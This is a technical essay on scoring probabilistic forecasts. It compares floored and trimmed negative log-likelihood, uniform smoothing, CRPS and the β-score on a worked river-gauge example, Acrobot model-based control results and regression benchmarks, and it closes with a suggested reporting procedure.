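The paper's text describes clamping the likelihood, which means scoring any value below a floor as the floor itself. The formula in its appendix instead drops the points below the floor and averages the rest. These two procedures can give very different results.

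### How well the scores predicted control

The test system was Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two links and a motor, which earns more reward the higher it swings. The controller tries 100 random action sequences in the learned model and carries out the first action of the best one. In one version of the system, the models predict raw angles, which jump from π to −π when a link passes the top, so a good forecast sometimes needs two peaks. The table gives results for this version, on test data collected by a simple controller. A reward of 0 equals random actions, and 1 equals the same controller planning with the true dynamics:

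| Model | Likelihood ratio | Outlier rate | R², one step | R², ten steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3 | 0.20% | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Neural network, fixed variance | 25 | 1.76% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Network predicting one Gaussian per variable | 120 | 0.56% | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Network predicting ten Gaussians, variable by variable | 143 | 0.22% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
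| Network predicting ten Gaussians, all variables at once | 137 | 0.40% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Linear regression has the lowest outlier rate but by far the worst control. Its low likelihood ratio suggests its forecasts are so vague that few outcomes fall below the floor. The outlier rate on its own therefore favours vague forecasts, as the pointwise minimum does.

The tables in Kégl and colleagues' paper only partly support their conclusion that R² ten steps ahead predicts control best. Across the five models above, R² has a correlation of 0.79 with reward, and the likelihood ratio has 0.91. In a second version of Acrobot, where the models predict sines and cosines that change smoothly, the correlations are 1.00 for R² and 0.76 for the likelihood ratio. The outlier rate has a correlation of −0.08 with reward in the first version and 0.25 in the second. Five models on one simulated system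 are not enough to determine which score is best.

The choice of test data mattered at least as much. On data collected with random actions, linear regression had a ten-step R² of 0.83 instead of 0.04, and most of the models did well, so scores on that data were of little use for judging control.

In the smooth version, the controller did as well using only the mean of each forecast as it did using the whole distribution. But when the controller used only the mean, a network trained on squared error did slightly worse (0.963) than the best single network trained on likelihood (0.987). Log-likelihood was therefore useful for training even though the controller ignored the predicted variances.

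### What a floor hides

When one of the 20 river sites has a faulty gauge, A has a better average NLL (1.42) than B (1.89). With the floor, B's NLL at almost every point at that site is 13.43 nats instead of about 26. This lowers B's average to 1.25, so B ranks first. Only the outlier rate still shows the failure, at about 4.9% for B and less than one in a million for A.

Dropping the points below the floor hides even more. It lowers B's average NLL to 0.63, almost the same as if the faulty gauge didn't exist. Over all the points, B's likelihood ratio is 0.88, so B does worse than a forecast that ignores both inputs. Dropping the points raises the ratio to 3.1, compared with 1.4 for A.

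A floor also removes most of the benefit of reporting higher uncertainty. If B reported a variance of 0.712 everywhere, its ordinary average NLL would fall to 1.25, but its floored average would fall by less than 0.01.

This happens because a floored log score is no longer proper. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes this about FluSight, a flu-forecasting competition that truncated the score at −10. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000. An honest forecaster loses 9.21 nats when it happens and about 0.0001 nats each time it doesn't. A forecaster who calls it impossible loses 10 nats when it happens and nothing otherwise, so their average loss is slightly lower. The same holds for any event rarer than about 1 in 8,100.

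For a continuous outcome, the effect of the floor also depends on the unit of measurement. If we measured the river in millimetres instead of metres, every density would fall by a factor of 1,000, and A's outlier rate would rise from less than 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,200. Dividing y by its standard deviation in the training data before setting the floor avoids this problem.

A floored likelihood should therefore never appear without its outlier rate, nor an outlier rate without an average score.

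### Medians and trimmed means

The median NLL does not depend on how bad the worse half of the points are. It is 1.15 for A and 0.37 for B. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of each model's worst points and averages the rest, so the result depends on that share. If we discard 1%, A still ranks first (1.38 against 1.54). If we discard 2%, B ranks first (1.25 against 1.36). Discarding 5% removes nearly all of the faulty gauge's effect.

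The median and the trimmed mean of the NLL are both improper scores, and both reward overconfidence. For outcomes from N(0, 1), the forecast with the best median NLL has a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. If we discard the worst 5% of the NLL values and average the rest, the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.87.

Trimming is useful against recording mistakes, because one mistyped river level can't change a trimmed mean much. But it removes real failures just as readily. An evaluator who suspects a mistake should check the record, correct or exclude it for every model, and list the exclusions.

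### Mixing in a uniform distribution

Another remedy changes the forecast instead of the score. With V possible outcomes, the smoothed forecast is

p_s(y) = (1 − α) · p(y) + α/V

The model's forecast can be smoothed by mixing it with a uniform distribution over all V possible outcomes, giving the uniform part weight α. The smoothed probability is never below α/V, so the loss on any point never exceeds log(V/α). Smoothing raises the loss by at most −log(1 − α) nats per point, or about 0.01 nats for α = 1%. The log score stays proper as long as the smoothed forecast is the one people will actually use.

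*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing to prove a limit on how much worse a language model can do on new text than on its training text. Such a proof requires a maximum possible loss, and the NLL has none. In the paper's rough example, the model chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and α is about 0.1, so the smoothed loss can't exceed 13.1 nats. Smoothing accounts for about 0.47 of the 1.8 nats in the limit. That is large compared with a training loss of around 2 nats per token, but most of it comes from the way the proof works. The smoothing alone raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats.

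Smoothing forecasts of a continuous outcome with a uniform distribution requires a bounded range. If we mix 1% of a uniform distribution between −10 and 10 into both river forecasts, no loss in that range can exceed 7.6 nats, and the average NLLs are 1.43 for A and 0.97 for B. B is the better forecast once it allows for a small chance of any river level. But its penalty at the faulty gauge now depends mostly on α and the range, so the evaluator should fix both before the test. Smoothing also makes the outlier rate useless at the usual floor, because no density in the range can fall below 0.0005, so the evaluator should calculate that rate from the original forecasts.

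### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, over all z

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and lower scores are better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error. If that value is wrong, the CRPS is still finite, whereas the NLL is infinite. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it has the same unit as y.

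A's average CRPS on the 20 sites is 0.56, and B's is 0.39. B's CRPS at the faulty gauge is 2.95, which is close to its average error there (3.2) and far less than the squared error of 10.44.

The CRPS is much less sensitive to overconfidence than the log score. Suppose B made the same predictions at the faulty gauge but with a variance of 10.44, which matches its errors there. Its CRPS at that site would fall by a third, from 2.95 to 1.94, while its NLL would fall by nine tenths, from 26.2 to 2.6. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version of the CRPS to remove the extra weight it gives to uncertain observations. Like the ordinary CRPS, the scaled version can be computed from samples of the forecast, without its density. They also derive proper scores that are robust to outliers.

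### The β-score

The β-score replaces the logarithm of the density with a power. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, write it as

S(p, y) = p(y)^(β−1)/(β − 1) − (1/β) ∫ p(t)^β dt

Higher scores are better. As β approaches 1, the score becomes the log-likelihood plus a constant. For β above 1, the first term can't fall below zero, however improbable the outcome. The integral doesn't depend on the outcome, and it keeps the score strictly proper by penalising forecasts that concentrate their density.

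If neither of two densities p and q exceeds M, a single observation can change the difference between their scores by at most

2M^(β−1)/(β − 1) + (1/β) ∫ |p(t)^β − q(t)^β| dt

With M = 1, the first term is 2 at β = 2 but 200 at β = 1.01, so a β very close to 1 guarantees little protection.

Raising β from 1.04 to 1.05 changes the top-ranked river model from A to B. At β = 2, B leads by 0.28 to 0.14.

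Choi and colleagues use the same β to fit each model and to score its leave-one-out predictions. They first tested the method on artificial data, with 80% of observations drawn from N(0, 1) and 20% from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. They compared a Gaussian model with variance 1 and an adjustable mean to a Student-t model with adjustable tails but a centre fixed at 3, so that the Student-t misses the bulk of the data. They ran 100 simulations at each sample size from 20 to 2,000. As the samples grew, the Student-t model won more often under the log score, while the Gaussian won more often under the larger values of β they tried, up to 1.1.

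Whether the Gaussian is the right choice depends on what the 20% represent. If they are measurement errors, the researcher wants a model of the other 80%. If they are real, the Gaussian gives almost no density to many outcomes that will occur. In the fixed-parameter version of the example, where the Student-t distribution has 2 degrees of freedom, each model's central 95% interval contains only about 79% of the observations. The researcher can't determine from the β-score that both models are poor or whether the extreme values are real.

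Their first application compares curves for how fast the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* grows at different temperatures, using 85 observations. Under the log score, a curve made of two straight lines beats a smooth curve by 16.1 nats, with a standard error of 7.7. The smooth curve wins at every β above 1 that they tried. Three observations account for 21% of the total absolute difference between the curves at β = 1 and 5.3% at β = 2, compared with 3.5% if all observations counted equally. The lead under the log score was only about two standard errors, so the reversal is less surprising than it looks. We also can't tell from the data which curve is correct.

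In the second application, one outlier has a much larger effect. The data are the positions of 625 cuts and other marks on the soles of five shoes, taken from a synthetic version of a forensic database. Some of the models assume that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground. They give other places a weight of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, practically zero, but one mark lies there. This mark accounts for most of the absolute difference between the two leading models under the log score. The models that ignore the contact surface win under that score, but those that use it win for every β above 1 that was tried.

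The β-score gives a sensible ranking here, since the contact surface clearly helps to predict the other 624 marks. But the models assigned almost no probability to something that happened once in 625 cases, and forensic experts use such models to judge how likely a coincidental match is. Smoothing would deal with both problems. Each sole has 11,472 possible positions, so mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution would limit the loss on the outlier to 14 nats instead of roughly 500, and would add at most about 6 nats to the total loss on the other marks.

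Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for several values of β, including 1, and treating a change in the ranking as a sign that it depends on the choice of score. They caution that the integral can be hard to calculate for outcomes with many dimensions, and that standard errors for these comparisons are less well understood than those for the log score.

### How heavily each score counts the failure

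The remedies can be compared by asking how many sites need a faulty gauge before A and B tie. A low share means that the score counts B's failure heavily. The two score columns assume that 5% of the sites are faulty:

| Score | A | B | Faulty share at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.42 | 1.89 | 3.1% |
| NLL clamped at the floor | 1.42 | 1.25 | 6.3% |
| MSE | 1.00 | 0.71 | 7.8% |
| NLL without each model's worst 5% of points | 1.30 | 0.61 | 8.4% |
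| NLL after mixing in 1% uniform | 1.43 | 0.97 | 11.5% |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.39 | 11.6% |
| β-score, β = 2 (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 27.6% |
| Median NLL | 1.15 | 0.37 | 41% |
| NLL without points below the floor | 1.42 | 0.63 | 77% |

Only the plain NLL ranks A first when 5% of gauges are faulty, but someone whose costs grow in proportion to the error has good reason to use the CRPS and choose B. Threshold-weighted scores are another option when only part of the range of outcomes matters. Evaluators should choose a remedy before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose the winner.

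### The choice of score in benchmarks

The same dependence appears in tests of many models on real data. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) used a range of proper scores to evaluate models on 101 regression datasets. Most of the focus was on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without retraining. The scores included the CRPS and the density power divergence, which is the β-score with its sign reversed and a different scaling. The ranking changed with the score, and some models that did well on point error ranked lower on probabilistic scores. The paper also cites a classification study by Merkle and Steyvers, in which the rankings by Brier score and log score had a correlation of only 0.15.

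*ScoringBench* therefore covers what two widely used benchmarks, TabArena and TALENT, mostly leave out because they rely on RMSE and R². But it uses ordinary cross-validation, so its rankings may not hold under distribution shift. Some differences between models are also small. On the CRPS, a version of TabPFN fine-tuned on another proper score had a mean rank of 11.1, while the original had 18.2. Yet by the paper's effect-size measure, even the original's gap from the top-ranked model was negligible.

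Training on a score doesn't guarantee the best result on that score. In their fine-tuning experiments, Landsgesell and colleagues used the energy score, which for an exponent b between 0 and 2 is

E|X − y|^b − ½ E|X − X′|^b

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. It equals the CRPS at b = 1 and the squared error of the mean at b = 2. The version of TabPFN trained with b = 0.5 ranked among the best at every b they used for testing, while versions trained with larger exponents didn't consistently lead on their own. The researchers suggest that limited training and model capacity may explain this, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause. An evaluator therefore has to measure each score that matters, whichever one the developers trained on.

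### A reporting procedure

No single number measures average performance, performance in the worst environment and overconfidence. In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained models of simulated walking robots on data from five controllers and tested them on data from unseen controllers, treating each controller as an environment. They set a partial precedent by reporting both the average and the worst log-likelihood over the unseen controllers. A penalty on differences in loss between the training environments improved both figures on all nine training sets.

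A full report can follow these steps:

1. Before the test, define the environments, put y on a fixed scale, and choose the main score, the floor and any smoothing.
2. Calculate the MSE and the log-likelihood in each environment, without a floor or trimming. Report the mean and the worst value of each, and name the worst environments.
3. Give the difference between models with a standard error calculated across environments.
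4. Report the outlier rate, both overall and by environment, and inspect the points below the floor. List any records that turn out to be wrong.
5. Add a simple forecast as a baseline, and state the number of environments and points.
6. If the average log-likelihood is infinite or depends on a few points, show a second score next to it, without replacing it.

The table applies this to the river models, using expected values for 20 sites with 50 points each, where one site has a faulty gauge. It adds two variants that make the same predictions but report different variances. "B, aware" reports a variance of 10.44 at the faulty gauge and 0.2 elsewhere. "A, overconfident" always reports a standard deviation of 0.25. The baseline is N(0, 2), which does not depend on either input.

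| Model | Mean MSE | Worst-site MSE | Mean log-likelihood | Worst-site log-likelihood | Outlier rate | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.42 | −1.42 | below 0.001% | 20 sites, 1,000 points |
| B | 0.71 | 10.44 | −1.89 | −26.21 | 4.9% | same |
| B, aware | 0.71 | 10.44 | −0.71 | −2.59 | below 0.001% | same |
| A, overconfident | 1.00 | 1.00 | −7.53 | −7.53 | 18.8% | same |
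| Baseline | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.77 | −1.77 | below 0.001% | same |

### How to read the combinations

A large worst-case MSE with a moderate log-likelihood at the same site, as for "B, aware", means that the model was wrong but reported suitable uncertainty. A user can act on that uncertainty by checking the gauge or falling back on another forecast. This variant has the best mean log-likelihood in the table, although its predictions are the same as B's. A controller that uses only the predicted mean will therefore make the same mistakes with either version.

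A small MSE with a very low log-likelihood, as for "A, overconfident", means that the predictions are good but the stated uncertainty is far too small. This is easy to fix, because multiplying the standard deviation by four restores Model A without changing its predictions. The outlier rate by site helps to identify this case. Here it is about 19% at every site, which suggests a general fault in the variance.

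B's outliers all come from one site, where about 98% of the points fall below the floor. This and the high MSE there indicate that the model failed under one condition without warning. Rescaling the variance everywhere would improve the log-likelihood but leave the worst-case MSE at 10.44, so the model needs to detect faulty gauges or give them less weight.

A low log-likelihood with no outliers usually means the forecast is too vague or slightly wrong almost everywhere. Comparing the log-likelihood with the baseline's shows how serious the problem is.

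The test size limits what can be concluded from any of these results. A's lead over B in mean log-likelihood is well within its standard error across sites. In a real test of this size, sampling noise alone would typically raise A's worst-site MSE from 1 to about 1.39.

A model that scores well on such a report may still perform poorly in use. Clark and colleagues tested a penalty that improved both the average and the worst log-likelihood, but neither measure correlated well with the rewards of controllers trained in the models. If a model will guide decisions, the evaluator should also test those decisions.
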